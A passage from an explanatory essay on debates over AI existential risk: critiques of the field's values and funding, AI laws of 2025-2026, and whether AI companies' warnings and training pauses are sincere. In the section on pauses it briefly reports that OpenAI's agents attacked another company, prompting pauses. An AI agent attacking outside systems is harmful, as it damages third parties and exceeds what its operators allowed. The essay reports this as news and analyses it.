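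They add that the people making these choices are unrepresentative. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and millionaires and billionaires provide a disproportionate share of its funding.

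Values can affect which AI policies people favor. Ord considers AI the largest existential risk this century, yet he recommended research into aligned AGI rather than a halt or delay. Someone who thinks humanity must eventually become posthuman could see never building AGI as a catastrophe in itself, while someone who only wants people to survive might prefer a ban. Cremer and Kemp think bans can work, and cite a 1976 treaty against hostile weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research into it.

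Cremer and Kemp also fear a "stomp reflex", in which governments use a threat to justify emergency powers. Nuclear weapons, for example, led the United States to give the president sole power to launch an attack that could kill millions. They cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers allowed for the severity of the disaster. Cremer and Kemp want scholars to study the causes of extinction separately from the ethics of why it would be bad, and to let a wider public deliberate about which risks to accept.

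In a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that some people had tried to prevent the paper's publication, largely for fear of offending funders. She did not know whether the fear was warranted. Several grantmakers replied that such criticism would not count against applicants, and some offered to fund more of it. Those were good responses, but researchers who depend on a few donors may still censor themselves.

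Other readers criticised the argument itself. One said the paper often asserted its case instead of arguing for it, and ignored the difficulty of including future generations in a democratic process. Another thought it too relaxed about a future without industry, in which nearly half of all children might die. A defender answered that stopping one technology, such as AGI, doesn't mean opposing all progress. Readers also disagreed about whether funders may favour applicants who share their values, as an animal-rights charity would. They may, but then agreement among the people they fund shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

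Cremer and Kemp's case for democracy is stronger for value judgments than for probability estimates. A representative panel could decide whether a peaceful world without new technology counts as a disaster, but it couldn't settle by vote how likely an AI is to escape control. Cremer and Kemp also accept that most people would want to avoid extinction, so the dispute about humanity's potential matters less if AI might kill everyone soon.

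### What governments have regulated

*Brainrot* (2026) suggests that companies tend to put effort into risks the law already covers, such as discrimination and hate speech, because breaking the law can bring fines or suspension, but it says this needs further research. If this is right, the effect of extinction talk on legislation matters more than its effect on what companies say. The table shows some of the main measures of 2025 and 2026.

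| Measure | Date | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Signed May 2025 | Present harm: intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones |
| EU duties for general-purpose AI models | In force from August 2025 | Both: documentation and copyright for most models, and severe risks for the most powerful |
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Catastrophic risk from the most advanced models |
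| China's rules on human-like AI services | In force from July 2026 | Present harm: how people interact with human-like chatbots |
| EU Digital Omnibus | In force from July 2026 | Present harm: new bans on AI-generated intimate and child-abuse images, but a delay for other duties |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Catastrophic risk from the most advanced models |

Legislators have acted on both the present harms and the existential risks of AI. The clearest setback for rules on present harms is the European Union's Digital Omnibus. According to the National Law Review, it postpones duties for high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and lending, to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission proposed the delay because technical standards were late and it wanted to reduce costs for businesses, not because it feared superintelligence.

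California's record offers mixed evidence for the distraction claim. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Two weeks after signing it, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill limiting employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers. That sequence fits the claim, but Newsom said he objected to the bill because its restrictions were too broad. A year earlier he had done the reverse, vetoing SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk, and signing several bills on deepfakes.

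Britain hosted an international summit on AI's existential risks in 2023, but concern about extinction has not led to a law there, even on extinction risk. The government's AI update of September 2026 listed no bill on the most advanced AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive legislation.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Loi and colleagues argue that extinction is a convenient worry for an AI company. Its profits are safe if superintelligence stays under control and no longer matter if everyone dies. In the meantime, safety research makes the company look responsible. A company that sincerely feared AI should sometimes accept costs that its rivals don't bear, whereas one that used the fear for advantage should prefer measures that cost it little or cost its rivals more.

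The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, fits either reading. Its signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By Willison's account, the number of signatories later reached 1,324. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter.

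Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman's statement that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would gain by cooperating but each has a reason not to. Two AI companies might both prefer a joint slowdown, but either would lose customers by slowing alone. If they were sincere, they would keep building and ask the government to restrain everyone. A cynical company that was ahead might do the same, because a joint slowdown could protect its lead.

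Signing the 2026 letter also did not commit anyone to an immediate slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, which had over 50,000 signatories according to the AI Safety Newsletter, went much further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and scientific consensus that it was safe. Still, corporate public relations alone does not easily explain why more than a thousand employees signed the 2026 letter in their own names.

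Amodei's warnings have drawn similar suspicion. Quartz said his January 2026 essay read partly as a "positioning statement" for his company. In September he published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which, according to ANI, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, which is consistent with sincere concern. The other steps depend on its rivals. Industry coordination could make everyone safer, but it could also protect the leading companies from competition, which is why competition law usually forbids rivals from agreeing to limit production.

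Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, instead implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Such warnings may help AI companies in the lead more than those trying to catch up, which could explain his response.

The training pauses are better evidence of willingness to make sacrifices. After the July intrusion, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after further incidents, it paused other training and tool use by its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when confident of additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, said that OpenAI had also shelved an October release.

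Those decisions delayed products, so they count against the claim that the companies never give up anything for safety. But OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company, and a business might stop to avoid lawsuits and regulation even if it didn't fear extinction. The pauses also don't fit well with the idea that addressing present harms competes with addressing future ones, because they responded to real damage and might reduce the chance of something worse.

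The White House accord of 29 September fits the critics' reading best. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The companies could therefore gain a reputation for responsibility while risking little. However, this doesn't prove that they wanted a weak accord. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules earlier that month, according to Reuters, and Trump had rejected them. The companies would give stronger evidence of sincerity if they agreed to penalties for breaking the accord, or let the auditor also examine discrimination and working conditions.
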